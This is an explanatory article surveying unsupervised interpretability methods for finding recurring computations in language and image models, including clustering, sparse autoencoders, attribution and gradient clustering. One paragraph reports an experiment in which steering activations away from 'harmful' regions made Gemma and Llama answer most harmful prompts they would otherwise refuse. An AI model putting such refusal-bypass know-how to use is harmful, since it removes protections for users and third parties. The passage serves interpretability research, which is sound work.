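# Finding Recurring Computations in Neural Network Activations Without Labels

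## What is a recurring computation, and where would one look for it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers during training, but not the numbers themselves, so nobody starts out knowing what each part of a finished network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by examining what happens between input and output.

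A *recurring computation* is an operation that the same parts of a trained network perform in the same way on many different inputs. A language model might have one such operation for closing brackets and another for copying a name from earlier in the text. Researchers can guess that an operation exists and test the guess. They can also record the network's internal activity on a large body of text and search for patterns that repeat, without deciding beforehand which operations to look for.

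Researchers searched records in this way before today's language models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes forerunners from the early 1990s. Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. Giles and colleagues sorted such states into a limited set and described the network as a machine that steps from one state to the next.

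### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and each token position has its own.

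Two kinds of parts read from the stream and add to it. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It compares the current position with itself and each earlier one, gives each a weight, and adds the weighted mix of their information to the current position. GPT-2 has twelve heads per layer. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) reads only the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get values for many intermediate units, then applies a simple function to each value. In the original transformer, this function replaces negative values with zero. A second table of weights converts the result into an addition to the stream.

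The MLP's intermediate units are called *neurons*. The word can also mean any single number inside a network, as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes before adopting the narrower meaning. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) also work with the intermediate units, and count 86,016 of them in six layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, or 14,336 per layer.

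If h is the vector that arrives at a layer, the layer does the following:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here Attn also uses the vectors at earlier positions. Barez and colleagues expand these two lines across all the layers, leaving out a rescaling step. The vector after any layer then equals the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far, so one can ask how much a particular head or neuron contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

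### What a recording contains

A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs on a given input, and an *activation vector* lists the activations of all the units in one layer at one token position. To record activations, one runs text through the model and saves these vectors. In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaMA-3-8B, saving a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each of 33 levels (the initial embedding and the 32 layers). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 10 × 33 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.35 million.

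Reading the block along its token axis gives an *activation stream*, the sequence of vectors the model produces as it processes the text. Reading it along the layer axis gives another stream, in which one token's vector changes as each layer adds to it. Attention heads use only the current and earlier tokens, so a new token doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions. A single pass over the sentence therefore produces the same record as feeding it in one token at a time.

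A recording of the residual stream contains running totals of what the model's components have added to it, but it does not show which components contributed or include the model's weights.

### State, use of parts, sequence

The simplest thing that can recur is a *state*, which happens when the model has nearly the same activation vector at two different moments. Researchers often measure how similar two vectors are by cosine similarity, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. When Wu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B a text in which "cheese" appeared twice, the two occurrences produced similar states in every layer.

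A *use of parts* can also recur, when a network uses the same neurons, heads or weights on different inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea. A network does not appear to use all its parameters on every input. On a given input, some weights respond only to directions in which the activation vector has no component, and a neuron whose activation is zero passes nothing on. If a network repeatedly uses certain parameters together on different inputs, they may belong to the same mechanism.

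Finally, a *sequence* can recur, meaning that the model goes through the same states in the same order. Wu and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, on strings in which ABCD appeared repeatedly. The internal states followed a recognisable sequence each time ABCD appeared. Order and context matter because an AB that stands alone and an AB that opens ABCD require different predictions.

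A recurring state is weak evidence that a network is using the same parts again, because different parts can produce the same state. In a small invented network, the residual stream has only two numbers, and the output is "four" whenever the second number exceeds 2. Neuron A responds to sums and neuron B to questions about animals. When either responds, its activation is 1 and it adds 3 to the second number.

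| Prompt | Starting vector | A | B | Final vector | Output | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plus two is | (1.0, 0.0) | 1 | 0 | (1.0, 3.0) | four | something else |
| The number of legs on a dog is | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 1 | (0.9, 3.1) | four | four |
| One plus three is | (9.0, 0.0) | 1 | 0 | (9.0, 3.0) | four | something else |

The prompt "two plus two" and the dog prompt produce identical outputs, and their final vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but they share no active neurons. The two sums both rely on neuron A, and their final vectors have a similarity of only 0.6. A method that groups final vectors would therefore put the dog prompt with the first sum and leave out the second. Recording the two neurons instead of the stream would have grouped the two sums together, so the choice of what to record partly determines what one can find.

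Real models can also use several distinct mechanisms for a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cite earlier findings of this in arithmetic, factual recall and code generation. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, account for differences in mechanism from the start. They group the texts that a model might write next using separate descriptions of each text's meaning and of how the prompt contributed to it.

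### Measuring what a part contributes

The last column of the table reports an *ablation*. Ablating a part means removing its contribution, running the rest of the network as usual, and seeing what changes in the output. The experimenter has to replace the part's activation with some other value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Other choices are the part's average activation and its activation on an altered input.

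Ablating parts one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is slow when a single layer has thousands of neurons. *Attribution* is a cheaper estimate of how much a part contributed to a given output. A common form uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. Shilov and colleagues score each neuron as

attribution = | activation × ∂ log p(predicted token) / ∂ activation |

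One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to score every neuron. In the invented network, with the second number as the output to explain, the gradient is 3 for both neurons. Neuron A then scores 3 on the sums and 0 on the dog, while neuron B scores 0 on the sums and 3 on the dog. The method estimates the effect of removing a neuron by extrapolating linearly from a tiny change, so it can miss nonlinear effects and interactions between parts, as Barez and colleagues note. It works best for proposing candidates to check with ablation.

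A real language model outputs a whole distribution of probabilities, and an ablation usually shifts it without flipping a single answer. The usual measure of the shift is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the distribution P before the ablation and the distribution Q after it:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x and is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 and "five" 0.1, and the ablated model gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping P and Q would give 0.51, so one has to state the order. Shilov and colleagues put the intact model first and count a prediction as preserved if the divergence is at most 0.2 and as disrupted if it is at least 0.7.

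### What "unsupervised" excludes and what it assumes

In most studies of internal mechanisms, the researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that call for it, and looks for the *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections that is supposed to carry it out. A common example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the usual procedure, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers score every connection on every prompt, average the scores over the prompts, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovers a target share of the model's performance, generally at least 80%. This produces one circuit per dataset without checking whether the model handled all the prompts in the same way. If the model used different mechanisms for different prompts, the circuit can be a blend of them.

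An unsupervised search uses no task, no labels on the inputs and no target concept. Wu and colleagues start with a target concept in one experiment, where they find the state that goes with "cheese" by averaging the vectors at every occurrence of the word. Another of their experiments is unsupervised. They fit a dictionary of typical vectors to all the vectors LLaMA-3-8B produced while processing Jane Austen's *Emma*, and only afterwards examine what the entries respond to.

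Even then, the researcher has made several decisions, including which measure of similarity to use and which dataset to search. The invented network showed how much the measure can affect the results. The dataset matters because a search can't find an operation that none of the recorded texts trigger. Shilov and colleagues drew ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical writing. They added half a million aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, so their search used some knowledge of tasks. They also report that their results are sensitive to the choice of data.

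The unit of analysis is a decision as well. Single neurons are convenient, but many are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Its first half turns an activation vector h into a long list z that is mostly zeros, and its second half adds up the corresponding dictionary entries to give an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

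‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on average over many vectors. The first term measures the error of the copy, the second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, and λ sets how strongly training favours a short list. The entries often respond to one recognisable thing where neurons respond to several. But the training goal is to reproduce activations, so an entry that turns up on many inputs shows first of all a recurring state. Whether the same parts did the work is a further question. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar complaint about methods that fit simpler functions to activations: it is hard to relate the fitted functions to the weights that actually compute.

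Searching without a task still relies on many assumptions, so the case for it rests on what it can find. Shilov and colleagues found, for example, a pair of neurons in layer 29 that suppresses the word "fraction". After the words "we could conceivably give", the intact model gives "fractions" a probability of 0.21, which rises to 0.74 without the two neurons. Researchers would be very unlikely to write test prompts for this behaviour. After the search, someone must still work out what each group of neurons does, and they could describe it wrongly, just as they could choose a task badly at the start.

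### The common steps

Most unsupervised methods follow the same steps but differ in whether they group moments in a text, whole examples, or parts of the model.

| Step | Wu and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | activation vectors in each layer | attribution of each connection, per example | attribution of each MLP neuron at the last token, per prompt |
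| Represent | directions of the vectors | the strongest connections, condensed to 20 numbers per example | a network of links between neurons that score highly on the same prompts |
| Group | moments with similar vectors | examples with similar attributions | neurons with strong links |
| Choose the number | 2,000, fixed in advance | a statistical criterion, or the known number of variants | six levels of fineness, pooled |
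| Test | correlation with parts of speech | each group's circuit on new examples | ablation on new prompts |

When order matters, the method uses *segmenting* instead of grouping. It cuts the stream of activity wherever one pattern changes to another. Choosing the number of groups or segments is a separate step because many algorithms return as many as the researcher asks for.

The tests differ most in strength. A correlation with parts of speech shows that a state varies with something in the text, but not whether the model uses that state. Ablation can show that a group of parts is *necessary*, if removing it changes the output, or *sufficient*, if the output survives the removal of a stated set of other parts. Sufficiency depends on how large that set is. Shilov and colleagues remove the other MLP neurons only in the layers under test and leave the attention heads and all remaining layers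 intact.

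## What do you find by grouping similar activation vectors?

The most direct way to look for recurring states is to collect activation vectors and use an algorithm to sort them into *clusters*, groups whose members are more similar to each other than to the rest by the algorithm's measure. In language models, the clusters often have an easily recognised theme, such as verbs, place names, or prompts in the same language. It is harder to establish whether the members of a cluster also share a computation.

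### How the algorithms form groups

*k-means* is the standard method. The researcher picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th activation vector and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm alternates between assigning every vector to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm converges, though not always to the best solution. Researchers therefore usually run it from several starting points.

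For the four vectors (−6, 10), (−1, 10), (1, 10) and (6, 10), whether k-means groups the middle two together depends on k. With k = 3 and starting centres at the first, third and fourth vectors, (−1, 10) is 5 away from the first centre and 2 away from the second, so it joins (1, 10). The middle centre moves to (0, 10), the next round changes nothing, and J is 2. With k = 2, the best solution groups (−1, 10) with (−6, 10) and (1, 10) with (6, 10), and J is 25. K-means itself gives no way to choose k.

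*Hierarchical clustering* produces a tree of groups instead of a single division. The agglomerative version starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward linkage, a common rule, merges the pair that increases J the least. A top-down version starts with large clusters and splits them. The researcher can cut either tree at a coarse or a fine level.

A third approach builds a *nearest-neighbour graph*. It links each item to its k nearest neighbours (this k counts neighbours, not clusters) and then searches for communities, which are groups with many links inside and few links to the outside. A common score for a division into communities is

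Q = Σ [ L/m − γ (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. L is the number of links inside a community, d is the total number of link ends its members have, and m is the number of links in the whole graph. The second term estimates how many internal links would occur by chance. γ is called the resolution, and a larger value favours smaller communities. The Leiden algorithm increases a score like this by moving items between communities, then treats each community as a single item and repeats. Only links between neighbours count, so a community can be long or curved, whereas k-means favours compact clusters around a centre.

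### Distance, centring and many dimensions

Grouping activation vectors requires a measure of similarity. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions, while Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths. If every vector has length 1, both measures rank pairs in the same order of similarity, because the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. Many researchers prefer cosine similarity because they assume that a network represents properties as directions, but it discards any information carried by length.

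Cosine similarity also depends on the choice of origin. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that residual-stream vectors share a large common offset, which makes any two of them look similar. *Centring* corrects for this by subtracting an average vector from each one before comparing them. The four vectors above have such an offset, since their second number is always 10, and their mean is (0, 10).

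| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 2 | 0.98 | −1 |
| (1, 10) and (6, 10) | 5 | 0.90 | 1 |

Before centring, both measures put (1, 10) closer to (−1, 10) than to (6, 10). After centring, (1, 10) and (6, 10) point the same way and (−1, 10) points the opposite way. If the offset is only a constant background, the centred comparison is more informative.

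The number of dimensions causes a different problem. If the 4,096 numbers in each vector were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, nearly all pairs of vectors would be between 88 and 93 apart, and nearly all cosines would be within 0.05 of zero. A vector's nearest neighbour would then be hardly nearer than its farthest. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so near and far vectors remain distinguishable, but many small irrelevant differences can still make them harder to tell apart. A common response is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. However, PCA can drop a direction that matters a great deal to the computation if the data vary little along it.

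Rumbelow clustered a stream of activations in a single pass, moving each centre to the running mean of its cluster. This often produced a few giant clusters that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the stream. Exemplar Partitioning therefore fixes each centre on a real activation, called the *exemplar*. A new vector joins the region of the nearest exemplar if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes an exemplar itself. This makes the regions depend on the order of the text.

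### Maps of image networks

Researchers used such methods on image networks before applying them to large language models. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) maps the activations of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Carter's team ran a million images through the network and saved one activation vector from a random spot in each. They laid the vectors out on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbours together when it flattens high-dimensional data. Then they drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a picture to represent each average. In a middle layer, some areas of the map showed leaves and others water or buildings. The grid divides the plane without regard to where the vectors bunch up, so its cells are not strictly clusters.

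In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) clustered activations without flattening them first. They usually averaged each unit's activation over the whole picture, so that an animal counted the same at the top as at the bottom. They divided each unit by its largest absolute value, because a unit that ranges up to 10 would otherwise outweigh one that ranges up to 1 in the Euclidean distance. They chose HDBSCAN over k-means because nobody knows beforehand how many concepts a layer contains. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and can leave scattered points out of every cluster.

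In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the first layer's activations already formed separate groups for left-leaning, upright and right-leaning 1s. A late layer of a larger network, ResNet50 V2, had a cluster of images of people holding fish. Almost all the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding one, so the network may have learned the scene instead of the animal.

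How the data was prepared affected these results. When Bäuerle and colleagues kept each unit's peak activation instead of its average, pictures with an artificial white background were grouped with pictures that only contained white areas. Using more images generally produced more and finer clusters. In an informal test, eight machine-learning practitioners mostly gave the clusters similar names, which is evidence that people can recognise a theme in them, but not that the network uses that theme.

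### Clusters in language models

An informal experiment in 2026 applied top-down splitting to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. It used k-means to sort a million centred vectors of length 1 from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then halved each cluster five times to reach 2,048. The first 64 clusters included separate ones for verbs, nouns, adjectives and place names. The noun cluster then divided into physical things and more abstract or social ones. The verb cluster did not divide sensibly, and "is", "was" and "are" appeared on both sides of the split. The finest level had separate clusters for "in" after a verb, "in" in medical text and "in" at the start of a sentence, so the grouping reflected context as well as the word itself.

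A language model judge could tell 20 examples from one cluster apart from 20 unrelated examples about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The comparison was uneven because each of the 64 clusters had roughly 161,000 candidates for its 20 best examples, while each SAE entry had about 39.

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, give more detail on the dictionary they fitted to LLaMA-3-8B's activations on *Emma*. (The same paper has a sequence method for small networks, discrete sequence chunking, which belongs with segmentation.) For M activation vectors X and K dictionary entries D, their unsupervised chunk discovery minimises

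L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ)

For each vector, the method finds the entry with the highest cosine similarity. It averages these highest similarities over all vectors and adjusts the entries to raise the average. This is close to k-means with cosine similarity in place of distance, since only the most similar entry counts for each vector.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer. Commas and adjectives activated similar entries in early layers and different ones later. Some entries correlated strongly with a single part of speech, such as possessive nouns, and these correlations were highest in earlier layers. But for each part of speech, the paper gives the highest correlation among the 2,000 entries, and with that many entries some will correlate well by chance, especially with a rare part of speech.

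The fit was also loose. In layer 10, the cosine similarity between a vector and its best-matching entry was typically around 0.5, although it was close to 1 for predictable tokens such as start and end markers. At 0.5, a single entry accounts for only a quarter of the vector's squared length, even with the best possible scaling. Increasing the dictionary size from 500 to 8,000 entries did not consistently improve the fit.

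Both studies judged clusters by whether people or language models could make sense of them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) could instead compare clusters with the known languages of the prompts. As part of a tool called FeatureFinder, they generated 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and represented each prompt by its SAE activations at layer 0 of a Gemma-2 model from Google. They rescaled the activations, applied PCA, linked each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and grouped the prompts with the Leiden algorithm. They then compared the clusters with the languages using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of prompts belongs together, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groups.

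| Method | Adjusted Rand index | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour graph with Leiden | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| k-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Random groups | 0.000 | −0.042 |

The graph method matched the languages best by a wide margin, but its score of 0.315 is far from a full recovery. The three real methods rank in the opposite order by silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the next one. A researcher without labels who chose by silhouette score would therefore have picked the method that matched the languages worst of the three.

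The graph's advantage over k-means may not carry over to other datasets. In a smaller test with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language, the default settings split the prompts into 271 clusters, and the index fell to 0.024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to having less data, but they report the comparison with k-means only for the larger dataset. FeatureFinder's next step uses labels that the researcher supplies to look for SAE entries that distinguish a group, so the tool isn't fully unsupervised.

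### One label or several entries

A cluster gives each vector one label, while an SAE describes it with several entries at once. One can write both as the same approximation:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

In k-means the d's are the cluster centres, exactly one z is 1, and the rest are 0. In an SAE the d's are dictionary entries, several z's can be active, and each can take any positive strength. (The SAE also adds a constant vector, which plays a role similar to centring.)

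The difference matters when properties combine. Suppose a model's state depends on the language and topic of the text, with 20 languages and 50 topics. A clustering that separates every combination needs 1,000 clusters, and none of them represents "French" in general. An SAE could use 70 entries and describe a French recipe as "French" plus "cooking", but only if the network represents properties as directions that add up. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) adopts this assumption for reasoning and maps each basic reasoning behaviour to one direction in the SAE's dictionary. Clustering doesn't need this assumption, but as Rumbelow points out, learning that a vector lies near regions A and B doesn't split it into A plus B.

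Rumbelow compared the two approaches on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled texts to pick the single best region or SAE entry, then tested how well it detected the concept in new texts. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Exemplar Partitioning scored 0.937 with 5,796 regions, and an SAE with 16,384 entries scored 0.911. Methods that fit a direction to the labelled activations reached 0.946.

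This is a good result for a method that needs much less compute, but it doesn't test single labels. The score was based on how similar each text was to the mean of a region, not whether the text fell inside it, so the region served as a direction. A classifier that only counts words also scored 0.931 on the same benchmark, so most of the task can be solved from a text's vocabulary, without any information about what the network did with the text.

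### Sorting the steps of a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE in a way that comes close to clustering. They studied nine "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They analyzed the reasoning by sentence because, in their view, a sentence usually performs one to three functions, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They collected 430,122 sentences from the models' answers to exam questions and averaged the activation vectors of the tokens in each sentence.

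The SAE's dictionary had between 5 and 50 entries, where SAEs usually have thousands, so each entry had to cover a broad category of sentences. The SAE kept only the three most active entries for each sentence. A language model then read 200 sentences per category, half of them the strongest examples and half random, and wrote a title and a description. Other language-model graders scored the categories on whether the descriptions picked out the right sentences, how well sentences fitted the categories, and how distinct the categories were. The scores levelled off at about 10 to 20 categories, and the final taxonomies had 5 to 15.

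To check the titles, a person who had not seen them named the 15 categories of one model. Eight names matched, six matched partly and one did not. In most of the mismatches, the person named a subject and the language model named a reasoning function. For one category, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the language model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider the language model's title more useful because it names a reasoning function. But they had instructed the language model to look for reasoning functions, and the same examples also fit the person's reading that the sentences share a subject.

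The categories are also less clearly separated geometrically than the titles suggest. Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure how distinct the categories were by the angles between the dictionary entries. The entries were nearly parallel (cosines close to 1), so the researchers had a language model compare the descriptions instead. The categories may still differ in small but consistent ways on top of a large shared component, but the evidence that they are distinct comes mainly from their descriptions.

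### Same content or same computation?

The main objection to all this work is that vectors can be similar because the inputs are similar. Languages, parts of speech and white backgrounds are properties of the input, and a network can represent them without performing any one operation on them. Better clustering of the same vectors can't determine whether the network performs a shared operation, as the invented network in the previous section showed. An *intervention*, in which the experimenter changes a state and measures the effect on the output, can at least show whether the network uses that state.

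Carter reports an early, informal case. The atlas for "great white shark" contained something that looked like a baseball, perhaps because the red stitching resembles a shark's open mouth. Pasting part of a baseball photograph onto a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". This confirmed, though only on one image, a mistake that people probably wouldn't have thought to test for without the atlas.

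The experiment on Qwen replaced a token's activation with one in the direction of a cluster's centre, at the original distance from the overall mean. After "import java", the unaltered model continued with Java's standard packages. When the replacement used the centre of a cluster for the token "org", the model continued with packages whose names begin with "org". So later layers responded to the cluster's average much as they would to the real token, at least in the two reported examples.

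Wu and colleagues also pushed LLaMA-3 towards writing about cheese by setting the relevant numbers in its activations to their "cheese" values. But they took those values from their labelled experiment and didn't intervene on the dictionary learned from *Emma*, so the evidence for its entries remains correlational.

Rumbelow's intervention covered more cases. Rumbelow built regions from the activations for 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts and noted which regions contained only one kind. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all harmful prompts fell into purely harmful regions at the layers that best separated the two kinds. When activations at layer 14 were moved away from those regions and towards the harmless ones, Gemma gave substantive answers to 28 of 32 harmful prompts and Llama to 29 of 32. The position of the activations therefore affects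 whether these models refuse.

Venhoff and colleagues accept that an SAE finds directions that explain variation in the activations, and that these directions may have no causal effect. They therefore trained a new vector for each category to push a base model (the model before its reasoning training) towards the thinking model's next token. The base model writes the text, but wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the SAE selects a category from the thinking model's state, and the system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. This closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the two models on mathematics problems when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, and about 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

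On two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, picking a random category reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse than it was on its own. The categories therefore carry information about which vector is useful at which position. But each vector was trained on the positions in its own category, so mismatching them would hurt performance under many ways of sorting the positions. None of the reported controls trained vectors on an arbitrary sorting, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from these particular categories.

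These experiments also all intervene on the state after the network has produced it. When a cluster's average has a predictable effect, later layers probably respond to that state in a consistent way. The experiments don't show whether the same heads and neurons produced the state for every member of the cluster. Testing that would require attribution or ablation across the whole cluster.

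## Can examples be grouped by how the model processed them?

Clustering activation vectors does not show whether the inputs in a cluster share a computation. Another method measures how much each part of the model contributed to the output on each input, then clusters the inputs by those contributions. These clusters have separated inputs that a model processes differently, most clearly when the inputs come from different tasks. But a cluster can still include inputs processed by several mechanisms, and may share a mechanism with another cluster.

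### What gradients and attributions add to activations

An activation vector shows which values the model computed, but not which of them affected the output. A neuron can respond strongly to the topic of a text and have almost no effect on the next token. An attribution accounts for this by multiplying the activation by the gradient.

Suppose a small network has four neurons, which respond to cooking, legal language, numbered lists and open brackets. The gradient is 0.1 for the two topic neurons and 1.5 for the other two. The numbers below are in the same order as the neurons above.

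| Input | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe after steps 1 and 2, next token "3" | (4, 0, 2, 0) | (0.4, 0, 3, 0) |
| Recipe with an open bracket, next token ")" | (4, 0, 0, 2) | (0.4, 0, 0, 3) |
| Contract after clauses 4 and 5, next token "6" | (0, 4, 2, 0) | (0, 0.4, 3, 0) |

The activations of the two recipes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and those of the two numbered lists only 0.2. The attributions have a similarity of 0.02 for the recipes and 0.98 for the lists. Clustering the activations would therefore group the inputs by topic, while clustering the attributions would group them by how the network predicted the next token.

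Gradients with respect to the weights carry similar information. Researchers usually take the gradient of the *loss*, which is −log p for the correct next token. Let x be the vector that enters one of the model's weight tables, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. The gradient g for the whole table is then the product δxᵀ, and for two inputs

cos(g₁, g₂) = cos(x₁, x₂) × cos(δ₁, δ₂)

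The first factor compares what the table received, and the second compares how its output affected the loss. If the second is close to zero, the gradients are dissimilar even when the activations are nearly identical. (This holds for a single token position. Over a longer text, the gradient is a sum of such products.)

Gradients still depend on the content of the text. The vector x is itself an activation, and δ depends on the token the model has to predict, so two inputs can have similar gradients partly because they have the same answer.

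### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) clustered weight gradients to explore their proposal that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they called *quanta*. A quantum might retrieve one fact or carry out one small algorithm, and the network either has learned it or hasn't. Under this proposal, larger models do better because they have learned more quanta.

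Their method for finding quanta in a trained model, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), has four steps:

1. Choose tokens that the model predicts well. Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model in the Pythia family, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens from a large text collection, all of which the model had predicted with a probability above 90%.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention layers and MLPs, and scale it to length 1. They left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, since these may reflect the input and output more than the computation.
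3. For every pair of tokens, compute the cosine c between the gradients and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1, s = 1 − arccos(c)/π.
4. Apply *spectral clustering*. This treats the similarities as links in a graph and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from them to give each token new coordinates, in which strongly linked tokens lie close together. K-means then sorts the tokens by these coordinates, in the published examples into 400 clusters.

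Many, but not all, of the clusters had a recognisable theme. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually in contexts where that token was expected for the same reason. One cluster contained numerical sequences that the model continued with the next number, whatever that number was. In a second model, trained on simple stories, some clusters captured a fixed phrase, such as "time" after "Once upon a". Another contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

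These descriptions come from reading the examples, as descriptions of activation clusters do. Michaud and colleagues did not use ablation to check whether the members of a cluster depended on the same parts of the model, and they present the clusters as examples of skills for others to study. They also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and QDG had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. That is a significant weakness, because copying from a repeated sequence is one of the best-studied computations in transformers.

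QDG puts each token in one cluster, which assumes that the model uses only one quantum to predict it. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens *monogenic*, after traits that depend on a single gene, and think the assumption is probably unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of just one, which suggests that most predictions draw on several quanta. They restricted QDG to confident predictions partly because they expected more of these to be monogenic.

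They also tried QDG on a small network with known subtasks. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks, and the network had to output whether the sum of three bits was odd or even, with a different set of three for each subtask. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. But the cluster sizes did not match the subtask frequencies. Subtask frequency fell with rank r roughly as r^−1.4, while cluster size fell roughly as r^−1.1.

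For the language model, Michaud and colleagues expected an exponent of −1.08 for the quanta, based on how the loss falls with model size, and measured −1.24 for the clusters. They describe the match as very rough and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The method was off by 0.3 in the test with a known answer, so agreement to within 0.16 provides little support for the theory.

Later work has been cautious about the clusters. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that the quanta found afterwards in a trained model often do not correspond to interpretable skills. They make this remark in their background section, citing the original paper, and did not test it themselves. They also object that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent, and they support this objection with their own evidence. They followed 91 simple tasks during the training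 of several models and found that the models mostly learned composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after their components. A prediction that needs both components doesn't fit a scheme with one skill per token.

### A circuit for each cluster

QDG groups tokens but doesn't identify the parts of the model that the tokens share. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) added that step. They clustered contexts from Pythia-70M with variants of QDG, using activations, gradients or both. They then looked for a circuit for each cluster, using the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as its parts.

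For each entry, they wanted to know how much the loss m would change if they set the entry's activation a to zero:

effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(unchanged)

The gradient-based estimate of this is −a × ∂m/∂a. It underestimated the effects of some parts in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues computed the gradient at ten points between zero and the actual activation. This technique, called *integrated gradients*, also captures effects that level off before the activation reaches its actual value. The researchers kept the entries and connections whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold. They also counted the SAEs' errors as parts, because the SAEs left out 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

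To get one circuit per cluster, they summed the effects over token positions and averaged them over the contexts in the cluster. This produced thousands of circuits from raw text with almost no human input.

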